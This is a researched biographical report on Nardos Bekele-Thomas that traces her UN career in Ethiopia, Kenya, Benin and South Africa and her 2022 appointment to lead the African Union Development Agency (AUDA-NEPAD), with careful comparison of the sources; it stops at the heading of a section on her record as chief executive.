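# Nardos Bekele-Thomas: from a United Nations career to the African Union Development Agency

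## Education and first United Nations posts, to 2008

Nardos Bekele-Thomas is an Ethiopian economist and the chief executive officer of AUDA-NEPAD, the African Union Development Agency. She took office on 1 May 2022, after a career mostly in the United Nations, where she led its work in Benin, Kenya and South Africa. *From vision to delivery*, a sponsored article in New African (27 September 2026), still names her as the agency's head.

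### UNDP and its senior posts in each country

She spent much of that career at the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), the UN's main development agency. UNDP pays for advisers, training, studies and small projects under a plan agreed with each government. Unlike the World Bank, it does not make large loans. In Kenya, for example, UNDP and the government signed a five-year plan in April 2004 (UNDP, 2007). The plan set broad outcomes and the outputs each required, and annual work plans listed the activities.

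The Resident Representative heads UNDP's office in a country and runs its programme there. The Resident Coordinator represents the Secretary-General on development in that country and coordinates all the UN agencies working there, including UNICEF and the World Food Programme. For about forty years, the UN normally gave both jobs to the same person.

That practice goes back to the late 1970s, when the General Assembly wanted one official to take overall responsibility for the UN's development work in each country. The *Annual Report of the Administrative Committee on Co-ordination for 1978/79* (1979) includes the standard letter of appointment, under which the official answered to the Secretary-General as coordinator and to UNDP's Administrator, its head, as Resident Representative. Some other UN organisations also used the UNDP representative as their own, and the official answered to their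 heads on their business. Agencies with their own staff in the country kept their own lines of command, so the coordinator was responsible for the whole effort but had little power to give orders.

In December 1979 the UN General Assembly affirmed that the Secretary-General would normally appoint UNDP's representative as coordinator, and allowed for exceptions. Neither document gives a reason for choosing UNDP. It was probably convenient, since UNDP's representative already stood in for other organisations.

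The drawback was that the person who coordinated all the agencies also ran one of them. IFAD (2018), the UN's fund for agricultural development, supported separating the posts to reduce potential conflicts of interest. The General Assembly agreed to the separation on 31 May 2018 (IISD, *UNGA adopts resolution on UN development system reform*, 2018). The draft it adopted, *Repositioning of the United Nations development system* (UN General Assembly, 2018), also gave the coordinator more authority. The heads of agencies in a country would report to the coordinator periodically on their contributions to the common plan, and the coordinator would appraise their performance.

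The change took effect on 1 January 2019. Coordinators moved from UNDP to the UN Secretariat and began to report directly to the Secretary-General, according to the *Report of the Chair of the United Nations Sustainable Development Group* (2019). In November 2018, UNDP's Administrator had written to everyone who held both posts to ask which one they wanted to keep. Of 129 serving coordinators, 11 went back to UNDP. The separate system needed its own budget of about $281 million a year, funded by voluntary contributions, payments by the agencies and a 1 per cent levy on tightly earmarked donations.

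Bekele-Thomas was working in South Africa at the time. A UN Population Fund (UNFPA) biography gives her both titles there, while the World Policy Conference's *Nardos Bekele-Thomas* (2020) calls her only Resident Coordinator. The reform probably explains the difference.

### The Moyale literacy campaign

Bekele-Thomas comes from Addis Ababa and was in her teens when revolution broke out in Ethiopia in 1974. The main source for her early life is an interview by Sylvia Wakhisi for the Kenyan newspaper *The Standard* in about 2015. In it, Bekele-Thomas recalls going to Moyale in 1975 to teach in a literacy campaign and staying for a year.

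One of the women in the campaign stopped coming to class, and Bekele-Thomas went to her house to confront her. The woman had three children and a husband who drank, and she had no time for lessons because she had to provide for the family. Bekele-Thomas calls the experience "a game changer". She remembers thinking that if this woman could cope, she herself could help many others like her to live better. She told the story forty years later, from a senior post in development work, so it is better evidence of how she explains her career than of what she planned at 18.

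Moyale straddles the border between Ethiopia and Kenya. Wakhisi's article seems to place her on the Kenyan side. It says she left her country at 18 and went back home when the campaign ended, and it describes Moyale as "not far from Ethiopia".

The campaign's history makes it much more likely that she taught on the Ethiopian side. Bekele-Thomas says the campaign took place under the regime of Mengistu Haile-Mariam, the officer who became Ethiopia's dictator. *Educating the Nation in Ethiopia*, a history of the country's schools, describes such a campaign in its chapter *The School Environment and The Revolution*. The military government launched it in December 1974 under the Amharic name *zemecha* ("campaign"), and sent about 48,000 students, secondary pupils and teachers to work from 397 stations in Ethiopia's own provinces. The government had little reason to post any of them to Kenya,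 and the UN Global Compact's *H.E. Madam Nardos Bekele-Thomas*, the fullest of her official biographies, says she lived in Ethiopia continuously from 1974 to 1982. No source states outright, though, which half of the town she taught in.

If she did serve in the *zemecha*, her year may have resembled the one the chapter describes. The young teachers carried kits containing booklets on health, farming and basic arithmetic, and an Amharic alphabet to hang on a tree or nail to a wall. Female students also taught women about diet, hygiene and childcare. The students spent more of the day on manual work than on teaching, since they were also there to build schools, clinics and latrines and to carry out the land reform. The government also wanted the students out of the capital because they were largely hostile to military rule.

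### Degrees and the question of a doctorate

According to Wakhisi's article, she enrolled at Addis Ababa University after the campaign, studied economic development and planning, applied statistics and political economy, and finished in 1982. The article also says that she received an award from Emperor Haile Selassie as the youngest girl in her university. The army deposed him in September 1974, so she would have been a student before she went to Moyale. Both statements can be true if the campaign, which closed the schools for two years, interrupted her studies.

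She then earned a master's degree in economic development, monetary economics and econometrics (the statistical analysis of economic data) from New York University in 1985.

It is less clear whether she also holds a doctorate. Some online sources claim that she earned a PhD at New York University, but Wakhisi, writing thirty years after her master's degree, describes her as still a PhD candidate there. The World Policy Conference credits her with a "Ph.D. Candidate Certificate". At American universities, a PhD candidate has normally passed the required courses and examinations but not completed the dissertation.

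Other biographies list no degree above a master's. They include those from UNFPA and the UN Global Compact, the Milken Institute's *Nardos Bekele-Thomas*, and a curriculum vitae on the website of Japan's development agency, JICA. The last three date from her time at AUDA-NEPAD, late enough to include a doctorate completed after the interview. Such texts are meant to present their subject well, and several mention her awards and professional memberships, so they are unlikely to have left out a PhD. On this evidence, she completed a master's degree and began a doctorate but did not finish it.

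### Postings from Addis Ababa to Nairobi

The dates in the table come mainly from UNFPA and the UN Global Compact. Both list the years she "lived and served" in each country, which does not prove that UNDP employed her throughout. The years in Ethiopia, for instance, include her time as a student.

| Years | Place | Post | Source for the post |
|---|---|---|---|
| To 1982 | Ethiopia | Research assistant and tutor at Addis Ababa University; programme assistant in UNDP's liaison office | Wakhisi |
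| 1983–1987 | New York | Master's student; regional programme assistant at UNDP; assistant in its regional water and sanitation programme | Wakhisi |
| 1987–1988 | India | Administrative officer, UNDP | Wakhisi |
| 1988–1989 | Bhutan | Not stated | – |
| 1989–1990 | Comoros | Not stated | – |
| 1990–1993 | Benin | Member of the Presidential Advisory Group | UN Global Compact |
| 1994–1998 | Uganda | Technical adviser to the government | UN Global Compact |
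| 1998–2001 | New York | Private sector policy adviser | UN Global Compact |
| 2001–2004 | New York | Country programme adviser for East and Central Africa, UNDP | UNFPA |
| About 2004–2008 | Kenya | Deputy Resident Representative, UNDP | UNFPA, UN Global Compact, Wakhisi |

Her first UNDP jobs were junior. She had tutored students in basic mathematics and statistics at the university in Addis Ababa before starting at UNDP as a locally recruited programme assistant. In New York, she assisted the principal technical adviser of a regional programme for water resources and sanitation. The UN had declared the 1980s a decade for drinking water and sanitation. Her first international posting was to India in 1987.

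In the 1990s she moved from administration to advising governments. According to her UN Global Compact biography, she helped start and design a programme in Benin on the "Social Dimensions of Development", which was intended to help the poor. Benin was then giving up one-party rule. In Uganda she advised on decentralised government and private business, in the years when the country wrote decentralisation into its 1995 constitution and a 1997 local government act. The biography does not specify who paid her in either country, or how much of the resulting policy was her work.

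As private sector policy adviser from 1998, she researched private business, supported African business associations and advised on small firms. She also worked with the African Business Roundtable and the Corporate Council on Africa to promote trade and investment through partnerships in American states, including Connecticut, New Jersey and Arizona. The Milken Institute places this job in her "early career", although she had already been working for well over a decade.

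From 2001 she was country programme adviser for East and Central Africa in UNDP's Regional Bureau for Africa, the headquarters department for the continent. Her biographies do not describe her duties, but such an adviser ordinarily follows a group of countries from headquarters, comments on their draft programmes and acts as the contact for UNDP's offices there. Wakhisi lists Chad, the Central African Republic, Cameroon and Gabon among the countries where Bekele-Thomas had lived and served, but none appears in the official lists of dates. All four are in Central Africa, so she may have covered them from New York in this post. Wakhisi also mentions consultancy work in Kenya after Bhutan, which the official lists also omit.

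The evidence for these years is thin. Only official biographies record her membership of the advisory group in Benin, the advisory post in Uganda and both advisory posts in New York. Wakhisi confirms only that she had served in those places. The information about her jobs before 1988 comes from the interview. The deputy's post in Kenya has the best support, since the interview and the biographies agree on it, but all of these accounts probably come from Bekele-Thomas or her employers.

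### Deputy Resident Representative in Kenya

A deputy Resident Representative is the second-ranking UNDP official in a country, under the Resident Representative. Bekele-Thomas held the post for more than four years before November 2008, when she left to lead the UN's work in Benin. UNFPA and the UN Global Compact both say she was responsible for drawing up and carrying out UNDP's programme in Kenya. The terms of reference for the 2007 review of that programme required the consultants to settle the details of their work with the heads of programme units and the "DRR (P)", presumably the deputy Resident Representative for programmes.

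Her time as deputy largely coincided with the 2004–2008 plan. Under that plan, UNDP helped Kenya's Capital Markets Authority draft a bill on venture capital, trained staff of the anti-corruption commission, worked with employers on workplace HIV/AIDS policies and supported field schools for nearly 20,000 farmers. It also worked with NEPAD, the New Partnership for Africa's Development, to prepare Kenya for the African Peer Review Mechanism, in which African governments assess one another. AUDA-NEPAD, the agency she now heads, later grew out of NEPAD.

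The reviewers judged that UNDP had raised money for the plan efficiently. They were less sure that all the projects would last, and they blamed some of the difficulties on the government's slow legislation and late payments. They do not list Bekele-Thomas among the people they interviewed. The results were the work of a whole office and its Kenyan partners, and her share cannot be determined from the review.

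CFA Society New York's promotional biography, *H.E. Madame Nardos Bekele-Thomas*, credits her with bringing civil society, business and the political parties together to find a solution to the violence that followed Kenya's election of December 2007. Kofi Annan, the former UN Secretary-General, led the African Union's formal mediation, which produced a power-sharing agreement in February 2008. As UNDP's deputy, she could well have convened meetings alongside the mediation, since the agency already worked with civil society and business groups, but the claim needs a better source than a speaker's biography.

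The same text praises her role in reforming Kenya's constitution and in devolution, the transfer of powers to the counties, but gives no dates for this work. Kenyans approved the new constitution in 2010, when she was in Benin. While she was deputy, UNDP paid for civic education before the 2005 referendum, in which voters rejected an earlier draft. The biography may combine her two periods in Kenya, the second of which began in 2013.

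## Leading the UN in Benin, Kenya and South Africa, 2008–2022

In November 2008 Bekele-Thomas left her post as a deputy in Kenya to lead the UN's work in Benin. She stayed until September 2013, according to UNFPA, and then returned to Kenya to head the UN team. In 2016 she moved to the Secretary-General's office in New York. Her last UN posting was South Africa, where she remained until she joined AUDA-NEPAD in 2022.

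A later biography from the World Policy Conference combines two of these posts, listing her as coordinator of the UN's work in "Kenya and Benin" from 2008 to 2013, but those dates fit only Benin. Wakhisi, who interviewed her in Nairobi in about 2015, says she had held the Kenyan post since September 2013, the month UNFPA gives for her departure from Benin.

In both countries she was UN Resident Coordinator and also UNDP Resident Representative, so she had more responsibility for UNDP's work than for that of UNICEF or the World Food Programme. According to her UN Global Compact biography, her duties included advising governments at the highest level, raising funds and delivering UNDP's programme.

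### The 2010 floods in Benin

Severe floods struck Benin in September 2010, almost two years after she arrived. They reached 55 of the country's 77 municipalities and affected about 680,000 people, or 8 per cent of the population, according to the United Nations' *Humanitarian Appeal 2011* (2010). At least 43 people died and more than 105,000 lost their shelter. The water ruined over 128,000 hectares of crops and farmland.

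Bekele-Thomas told UN News that "needs are very high because of the floods" and promised a response as quick and effective as possible (*Benin*, 2 November 2010). The aid came from the separate agencies. UNICEF had supplied 262,000 water purification tablets and hygiene materials for 150,000 people, and the World Health Organization had sent a kit for treating 1,000 cases of cholera. The World Food Programme and its partners had just fed about 2,450 people in Zangnanado, one of the worst-hit places. The UN refugee agency was about to hand out some 430 tents, but around 200,000 people needed shelter, most of them staying with other families.

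That month the UN agencies, the Red Cross of Benin and other aid groups, in consultation with the government, asked donors for $46.8 million to fund 21 projects over six months. Bekele-Thomas was the contact for the appeal. By 15 November donors had given about $4.5 million, or 10 per cent. Shelter and household goods had received $1.5 million of the $17.4 million requested, and education and early recovery had received nothing.

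These figures date from the first weeks of the appeal, so they do not show how much it eventually raised. The appeal also came in the same year as the Haiti earthquake and the Pakistan floods, which had drawn very large sums from the same donors. Slow funding was not unique to Benin or its UN team, as Burkina Faso's flood appeal was two months older and had reached only 14 per cent.

### Benin's voter roll and UNDP's programme

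UNDP's most contentious project in Benin was probably its support for a new electoral roll. Since 1990 the country had used manual voter lists, which left room for mistakes and fraud. Work on a permanent computerised roll began in 2009, after repeated requests from civil society and with help from foreign partners. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, reports fierce arguments over how the roll was compiled but considers it a notable advance.

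Benin used the roll for its presidential and parliamentary elections in 2011. The roll was meant to make elections more credible, but two years later Benin was still correcting it, which was a reason the local elections due in March and April 2013 did not take place. UN Benin's *2013 Resident Coordinator Annual Report Benin* explains that the bodies responsible for the corrections had started late. Beninese institutions, not UNDP, caused the delay. Some politicians tried to go back to a handwritten list, but the Constitutional Court insisted on the computerised one, and parliament had to pass a law to keep the existing councils in office.

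UNDP gave its own account of these years in *Projet de descriptif de programme pour le Bénin (2014-2018)* (2013), the draft of its next country programme. It reported that, with its support, 25 of roughly 30 ministries had drawn up a strategy and put it into operation, compared with 4 of 26 in 2008. The government had also set up an office to evaluate public policy, and parliament had a popular radio station that broadcast its debates. UNDP's training in farming and business was more modest. The baselines for the new programme suggest that, in a country of 9.1 million, about 1,000 young people had trained in running a farm business and 450 had received equipment or money to start one.

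According to the same document, earlier reviews, including one in June 2011, found that UNDP's projects were scattered and did too little to reinforce one another. They also found too little national ownership, too few strategic partnerships and not enough fundraising. Benin's poverty rate rose slightly, from 35.2 per cent in 2009 to 36.2 per cent in 2011. UNDP's budget was far too small to determine that figure, but the rise is a reminder that a ministry's strategy does not necessarily make people better off.

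### The failure of joint programming

The harshest judgement on the UN's work in Benin under Bekele-Thomas concerns coordination. All 15 agencies, including the World Bank, had signed up to a common plan for 2009–2013 worth $329.84 million. *Evaluation finale UNDAF 2009-2013* (Faye and Zinsalo, 2014), a provisional report by two consultants, assessed the plan a year after she left.

Faye and Zinsalo thought well of each agency's work. The agencies had helped the government make policy, created jobs and sources of income, and supported health care, schools and administrative reform. Money was not the problem either. They could not get complete accounts from every agency, but the seven with figures available had raised and spent twice the planned amount.

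The evaluators found that the common plan had added very little. Joint programming had largely failed, even on themes where the agencies had already worked out joint projects, and some of those projects were never carried out. The agencies shared a few services, such as security, travel booking and banking, but otherwise they mostly worked alone. The evaluators thought the agencies could have achieved the same results without the plan.

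Faye and Zinsalo offer several reasons. The agencies were good at raising their own money and had little incentive to share projects. The common plan had no action plan, so once it was finished each agency wrote its own programme. The government had formally adopted the principle of "One UN" and thought its part was done. There was also a belief that many separate channels would bring more aid into the country than a single one.

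The Resident Coordinator's job was to bring the agencies together, so this criticism applies to Bekele-Thomas more directly than any other from these years, although the evaluators' summary does not mention her. She had some excuse, because the plan took effect about two months after she arrived, so others must have designed most of it, and coordinators could not then give orders to other agencies. But she had almost five years to press for joint projects, and few resulted. The UN reform of 2019 addressed much the same problem.

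UNDP's independent evaluators have little to add. Their *Assessment of Development Results* for Benin covers 2004 to 2008, almost entirely before her time.

### Kenya: devolution and the Ethiopian border

Bekele-Thomas returned to Kenya a few months after its 47 new county governments began work under the 2010 constitution. In 2014 UNDP drew up a four-year programme to support them. Its partners were 21 of the counties and five national bodies, including the Ministry of Devolution and Planning, according to UNDP's *End Term Evaluation for the Integrated Support Project to the Devolution Process* (2019). CFA Society New York praises her role in devolution, probably because of this programme, which began under her and continued for about two years after she left.

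The other notable programme concerned the border around Moyale, where she had taught in the literacy campaign of 1975. It covered Marsabit County in Kenya and the Borana and Dawa zones in Ethiopia, areas with a history of conflict between communities. It aimed to reduce violence and poverty together by training local institutions, creating other ways to earn a living and encouraging trade across the border, according to UNDP's *Cross-border cooperation between Ethiopia and Kenya for conflict prevention and peacebuilding*. UN Kenya says the programme was also meant to tackle violent extremism and human trafficking.

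Bekele-Thomas also linked development to peace. "Without peace, there is no development," she says in an undated profile on the website Peace Talks, from her years in Kenya. She adds that it is up to each individual to be a peacemaker.

Kenya's government, the UN and civil society groups started a joint programme in 2015. Global Issues' *Kenya and Ethiopia Join Forces to Advance Peace, Security, Development and Hope* (2017) reported that local conflicts had diminished and that the Somali armed group Al-Shabaab had lost some of its appeal to young people. The article cites community elders as confirmation. They would know whether the fighting had eased, but their accounts are not a measurement and cannot show that the programme was the cause.

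Global Issues also lists the completed road from Isiolo to Moyale among the gains. The European Union paid for part of that road, and a major highway would have increased trade with or without the UN's peace work.

A larger test of the programme came after Bekele-Thomas had left. UNDP carried out a project in the Marsabit–Moyale area from February 2018 to July 2021, with the Ethiopian and Kenyan authorities as partners, according to its *Final Evaluation of the Cross–Border Cooperation Between Ethiopia and Kenya*. An EU trust fund supported the project. Bekele-Thomas can take some credit for the start of the cross-border work, but the project's results belong mainly to her successors.

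As in Benin, UNDP's independent evaluators did not cover her term in Kenya. They examined the country in 2013 and again for the years 2018 to 2021, according to UNDP's *Independent Country Programme Evaluation* (2022). Consultants reviewed the period in between, among them Ncube, Ngandu and colleagues (2017) in *UNDP Kenya Country Programme Document (2014-2018) Mid-Term Evaluation*.

### The 2015 award

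While she was in Kenya, the African Union–Diaspora African Forum named her a "2015 Woman of Excellence". Other recipients included Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, then president of Liberia, the former Malawian president Joyce Banda, Winnie Madikizela-Mandela of South Africa and Kenya's former first lady Mama Ngina Kenyatta. Most were far better known than she was. Her official biographies still mention the award but do not give the forum's reasons for choosing her, so it is better evidence of her standing than of any particular achievement.

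She told Wakhisi that the honour had made her want to work harder. "I always take risks and go beyond my calling", she said, adding that institutional barriers did not constrain her. That may well be true of her temperament, but the evaluation of Benin's common plan, finished the year before, had described a UN team heavily constrained by such barriers.

### The Secretary-General's office, 2016–2017

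Her next job was at UN headquarters. As senior director, she was in charge of the overall management of the connected offices of the Secretary-General, the Deputy Secretary-General and the Chef de Cabinet, who is the Secretary-General's chief of staff.

UNFPA dates the post to 2016–2017, while the UN Global Compact mentions only 2016 and names Ban Ki-moon as the Secretary-General she served. Ban's term ended on 31 December 2016, so if UNFPA's dates are right, she also worked under his successor, António Guterres. The biographies describe her responsibilities in the post but report no results, which is not surprising for an internal management job.

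### When she began in South Africa

On 24 May 2019 South Africa's foreign minister, Lindiwe Sisulu, welcomed Bekele-Thomas's appointment as UN Resident Coordinator. *Bekele-Thomas appointed as top UN rep in SA* (2019), from the government news service SAnews, reported this and gave her previous post as senior director in New York. That job had ended in 2017, and according to UNFPA she went from it to serve as both Resident Coordinator and head of UNDP in South Africa. She had therefore probably been in the country for some time, although the SAnews report alone suggests that she had just arrived.

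The separation of the two posts in January 2019 could reconcile these accounts. If UNFPA's titles are correct, she must have started in South Africa before then, and in 2019 she would have stayed on as coordinator but moved to a new employer, the UN Secretariat. The government could easily have treated that as a new appointment. SAnews does call her a direct representative of the Secretariat, and its report doesn't mention UNDP.

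This explanation is likely but not certain. Biographies can get titles wrong, and the UN Global Compact's, written after she had joined AUDA-NEPAD, still lists both titles for her time in South Africa. SAnews, oddly, also did not mention any earlier service in the country. But if she did arrive in 2019, more than a year of her career is missing from every biography. She most likely began in late 2017 or in 2018 with both jobs, and kept only the coordinator's from January 2019. The minister welcomed her in May 2019, but that date should not be given as the start of her posting.

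### The UN team in South Africa

Seventeen UN agencies operated in South Africa at the time. Sisulu wanted their work to follow the government's priorities, and named jobs, education and skills, health care and rural development. After the reform, Bekele-Thomas had more authority to bring this about than she had in Benin, but she no longer directly controlled UNDP's staff and programme.

The World Policy Conference, introducing her as a speaker, says that she "led successful efforts" in South Africa to carry out the 2030 Agenda, the UN's global development goals. It gives no figures or examples.

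UNDP's independent evaluators studied South Africa in 2024, for the first time since 2009. UNDP's *Independent Country Programme Evaluation* (2025) covers the 2020–2025 programme, including the COVID-19 pandemic and roughly her last two years in the country. By then, however, UNDP had its own Resident Representative, and credit or blame for its programme would go first to that office.

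## The agency's mandate and her selection to lead it, 2018–2022

Bekele-Thomas took over the agency in 2022. Its headquarters are in Johannesburg, South Africa, where she had been leading the UN team. The agency grew out of a programme of five governments and took its present form only between 2018 and 2020, so its powers and chain of command were still new when she arrived.

### From NEPAD to AUDA-NEPAD

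In 2001 the leaders of Algeria, Egypt, Nigeria, Senegal and South Africa launched NEPAD, the New Partnership for Africa's Development. African governments would commit to governing better and hoped in return for more aid, investment and trade from rich countries. A secretariat in South Africa ran the programme, at first largely outside the African Union, which replaced the Organisation of African Unity in 2002. The Union absorbed the secretariat in February 2010 as the NEPAD Planning and Coordinating Agency, according to AUDA-NEPAD's *Who we are*. Ibrahim Mayaki, a former prime minister of Niger, had become chief executive officer in 2009.

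The next change came from a wider reform of the Union under President Paul Kagame of Rwanda. Mayaki explained in an interview with Roby (2019), in *Q&A*, that Kagame had concluded the Union needed to carry out its decisions on development faster. In January 2017 the Assembly, the Union's highest body, considered turning the planning agency into a development agency, and it approved the idea in July 2018.

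The African Union's *Decision on the Transformation of the NEPAD Planning and Coordinating Agency* gave the new agency its own legal personality, which generally allows an organisation to sign contracts and own property in its own name. The decision left the mandate and statute for later. The Assembly outlined the mandate that November and settled on the double name AUDA-NEPAD. In February 2019 the African Union's heads of state delegated approval of the statute to the Executive Council, made up of ministers from the member states. The council adopted it in Niger on 4 and 5 July, according to AUDA-NEPAD's *The African Union Development Agency-NEPAD*.

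Mayaki told Roby that the agency did not differ in nature from its predecessor and that the change was "a question of expansion and clarity in mandate". His description seems fair, since the agency kept its office, its staff and its chief executive.

### Agenda 2063

The agency's main purpose is to help carry out Agenda 2063, the African Union's long-term plan for the continent. The Union adopted the plan in 2015 and carries it out through ten-year plans. The first ran until 2023, so it had less than two years left when Bekele-Thomas took office.

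Agenda 2063 combines broad aims, such as inclusive growth and closer unity, with specific flagship projects. The African Union's list includes a high-speed railway linking capitals and commercial centres, a continental free trade area, a single market for air transport and an African passport. It also includes a dam at Grand Inga, on the Congo River, that would generate about 43,200 megawatts. Another project was to end all wars on the continent by 2020, a deadline that the Union missed and that no development agency could have met.

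### The two parts of the mandate

The agency's first task is to coordinate and execute priority regional and continental projects, according to AUDA-NEPAD's *Mandate and Business Plan of the African Union Development Agency-NEPAD* (2019). Its second is to support member states and regional bodies. This includes building their capacity, giving advice based on research, raising money and acting as Africa's technical contact for development partners.

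The agency's coordination of projects is clearest in infrastructure. In February 2023 the Union held a summit in Dakar on financing its priority roads, railways, power lines and other cross-border works. The African Union's *Decision on the Report of H.E. Paul Kagame* (2023) asked the agency to work with the Commission, the African Development Bank and the Regional Economic Communities to set up a system for monitoring whether the promised money arrived and the projects went ahead. The agency would track the projects, and governments, banks and companies would finance and build them.

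According to the African Union, the agency starts projects to test whether an idea works, so that governments can adopt it in their national plans. This is a more modest role than the word "execute" can suggest.

The agency often raises money by persuading others to invest. Mayaki told Roby about a "5 percent agenda", which encouraged African pension funds to put at least 5 per cent of their assets into African development projects. The agency also works on guarantees, under which a third party covers some of an investor's losses if a project fails. In February 2020 the Assembly estimated the financing gap for African infrastructure at $90 billion. In its *Decision on the Report of the NEPAD Heads of State and Government*, the African Union asked the agency to work with the African Development Bank to support a joint guarantee platform, so that more lenders would accept the risk.

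### What the agency cannot do

The agency's mandate does not allow it to bind governments. It can recommend a policy, help draft it and look for funding, but it cannot pass laws, set national budgets or order a ministry to act.

In the Abuja Declaration of 2001, African governments promised to spend 15 per cent of their budgets on health. The Assembly was still reaffirming the target in February 2023, when it asked the agency, the Commission and Africa CDC, the Union's public health body, for a fully costed plan up to 2030. The agency could help work out the cost, but only governments could put the money in their budgets.

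The same limit applies to treaties, since each state decides whether to ratify them. In its February 2022 *Decision on the Endorsement of the Outcome of the Third Midyear Coordination*, the African Union Assembly called on the agency and other bodies to help member states bring agreements on trade and free movement into national law.

The agency also depends for funding on the states it is supposed to help. In 2023 the Assembly acknowledged the agency's "budgetary and financial challenges" and urged members to increase their voluntary contributions substantially. The African Union only proposed exploring compulsory funding. The heads of state had also decided to create a development fund, but the agency had not yet put it into operation.

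When Bekele-Thomas coordinated the UN agencies in Benin, her success depended on organisations she did not control. The same would be true at AUDA-NEPAD, although she would have her own staff and programmes.

### The Orientation Committee and its founding members

The Heads of State and Government Orientation Committee gives the agency political direction and reports to the Assembly. Its 33 members are the eight states that chair the Regional Economic Communities, such as ECOWAS in West Africa and SADC in southern Africa, and five states from each of the Union's five regions.

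An overview on the African Union's website still describes the committee as due to disband from January 2018 under the reform. Instead, the Assembly enlarged it that July from 20 members to 33 to make it more inclusive. Membership was to rotate every two years, and the chair was to alternate between founding and other states after a single two-year term. Kagame became chair in February 2020, but the Assembly did not endorse his successor, Egypt's president Abdel Fattah al-Sisi, until three years later, in February 2023.

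Under rotation, the five states that had launched NEPAD would lose their guaranteed seats. When ministers reviewed the draft statute in Cairo in May 2019, Egypt, Algeria and Senegal objected that it no longer named the founders, according to the African Union's *Relatório da 4ª Sessão Extraordinária do Comitê Técnico Especializado* (2019). South Africa proposed a text that named all five, and the meeting accepted it, although the three objectors maintained their reservations.

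The Assembly settled the matter in February 2020 by letting the five founders keep their seats permanently. Two are in North Africa, two in West Africa and one in southern Africa, so Central and East Africa have no permanent member. Ethiopia, Bekele-Thomas's country, can hold only a rotating seat. It was not among the members from 2020 but was among those from 2023.

### The steering committee and the Commission

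Presidents can't follow an agency's daily work, so each member of the Orientation Committee appoints a personal representative to a steering committee, which connects the leaders with the agency. In the NEPAD years, the steering committee drew up the terms of reference for programmes and oversaw the agency's activities.

Under the African Union's 2018 decision, the chairperson of the African Union Commission, the Union's secretariat in Addis Ababa, was to supervise the agency and co-chair the steering committee with the state heading the Orientation Committee. In February 2020 the Assembly replaced the Commission's chairperson as co-chair with the chairperson of the Union, a head of state who normally holds that office for one year.

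This brought the agency closer to the presidents. When Bekele-Thomas took over in May 2022, the steering committee's co-chairs were advisers to Kagame, who chaired the Orientation Committee, and to Senegal's president Macky Sall, who chaired the Union. But the 2020 decision did not withdraw the Commission's supervisory authority. The text the ministers accepted in Cairo also gave the Orientation Committee supervisory authority over the agency's strategic direction. A chief executive could receive instructions from both the Commission and the Orientation Committee, and neither decision provides for a disagreement between them.

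The agency's work also risked overlapping with the Commission's. The Commission has departments for agriculture, infrastructure and energy, education and science, and health, while the agency runs programmes on food security, infrastructure, science and skills. In 2020 the Assembly called on both to keep harmonising their work, in the African Union's words, "to prevent duplication of roles".

Mayaki answered that the agency should connect the Commission, the regional blocs and the member states, and report on progress with Agenda 2063. The details of this division of labour were still unsettled three years after the interview. At the February 2022 summit that endorsed Bekele-Thomas, the African Union's leaders asked the institutions to agree with member states on the remaining sectors.

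### The search for Mayaki's successor

By February 2020 Mayaki had been chief executive for eleven years. The Assembly extended his appointment until it had a replacement and urged the Commission to finish recruitment by the next summit, in early 2021. It also asked member states to encourage their citizens to apply. The recruitment had to follow the Union's staff rules and earlier Assembly decisions, so applications were open and the final choice was political.

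The Commission missed the deadline. In February 2021 the African Union's Assembly extended Mayaki's term again and asked the Orientation Committee to recommend a candidate. The Assembly also made an exception to the usual procedure by allowing the Mid-Year Coordination Meeting, a smaller gathering of African leaders and the heads of the regional blocs, to endorse the new chief executive provisionally in July 2021. The Assembly would take the final decision in February 2022, in accordance with Article 10 of the agency's statute. The exception was probably meant to save time, because the full Assembly normally meets only once a year.

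African Union leaders had planned to meet in N'Djamena, the capital of Chad, on 4 July, according to the African Union's *Decision on the Date and Venue of the Third (3rd) Mid-Year Coordination*. They met online on 16 October instead. Four days before the meeting, the African Union (2021) told journalists that the leaders would consider the "provisional appointment of the CEO of NEPAD". The Presidency of South Africa listed the same item.

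It is not clear what they decided. The Union's statement after the meeting, which appeared in The Guardian Nigeria's *African Union, RECS and RMs meet to coordinate implementation of the continental* (2021), covered integration, the division of labour and COVID-19 but did not mention the post. The summary of the African Union's *Report of the Third Mid-Year Coordination Meeting Held on 16th October 2021* (2022) does not mention the post either, although it lists the agency's chief executive among those attending. The Assembly adopted the meeting's recommendations the following February, but its decision does not mention the appointment.

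### 2021 or 2022?

Some accounts date Bekele-Thomas's appointment to 2021, probably because it was on the leaders' October agenda and a reader could easily assume they had made it then.

The better evidence points to February 2022. According to the African Union's *The 39th Session of the NEPAD Heads of State and Government Orientation* (2022), a notice dated 3 February, the Orientation Committee appointed a new chief executive at its 39th session and would submit the name to the Assembly for endorsement. The notice does not name the appointee. If the October meeting had already endorsed her, the committee would have had little reason to make an appointment in February. But it may only have been confirming an earlier choice, so a provisional endorsement in 2021 remains possible.

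The Assembly met in Addis Ababa on 5 and 6 February 2022. According to the United Nations (2022), it "welcomed and endorsed" Bekele-Thomas's appointment and entrusted her with full charge of the agency as its legal representative. SABC News (2022) reported that Ethiopia's president, Sahle-Work Zewde, a former senior UN official, announced on 6 February that the Assembly had "just" confirmed Bekele-Thomas. The African Union (2022) also dates both the appointment and the endorsement to that summit. Because the Assembly had kept the final decision for itself, this report dates her appointment to February 2022 rather than October.

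SABC News also dates her South African posting from May 2019, perhaps relying on the foreign minister's welcome that month.

In its announcements, the Union did not name any other candidates or explain why the committee preferred her. Diyana Gitera, the Rwandan co-chair of the steering committee, came closest to giving a reason when, after the decision, she praised Bekele-Thomas's "extensive experience in multilateralism". Her UN career was relevant because she had spent years working with governments and raising money from donors, both of which are central to the agency's mandate.

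The length of her first term is less certain than its starting date, because the Assembly's decisions of 2020 and 2021 do not state how long a chief executive serves. The best indication is sponsored content in African Business, *AU Assembly endorses AUDA‑NEPAD priorities* (2026), which reports her renewal for "a further four-year term". "Further" suggests that her first term was also four years, which would fit the dates.

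### Taking office

Bekele-Thomas took office on 1 May 2022 as the first woman to lead the agency. On 6 and 7 May she and Mayaki held a handover retreat in Johannesburg with members of the steering committee. Mayaki called AUDA-NEPAD the only continental development agency in the world. Bekele-Thomas said that expectations were "very high" and that the agency needed to be more agile because "the world as it is, is a world of crises". She also wanted Agenda 2063 to become "an agenda of the people of Africa".

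The agency would have to change internally to become more agile. In July 2019 the Executive Council had approved a new staff structure and allowed three years to put it in place. That period ended two months after she arrived, with the work unfinished. In February 2023 the African Union's Assembly asked the agency to speed up its internal reorganisation and to explore opening more national and regional offices.

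## Her record and public positions as chief executive, 2022–2026

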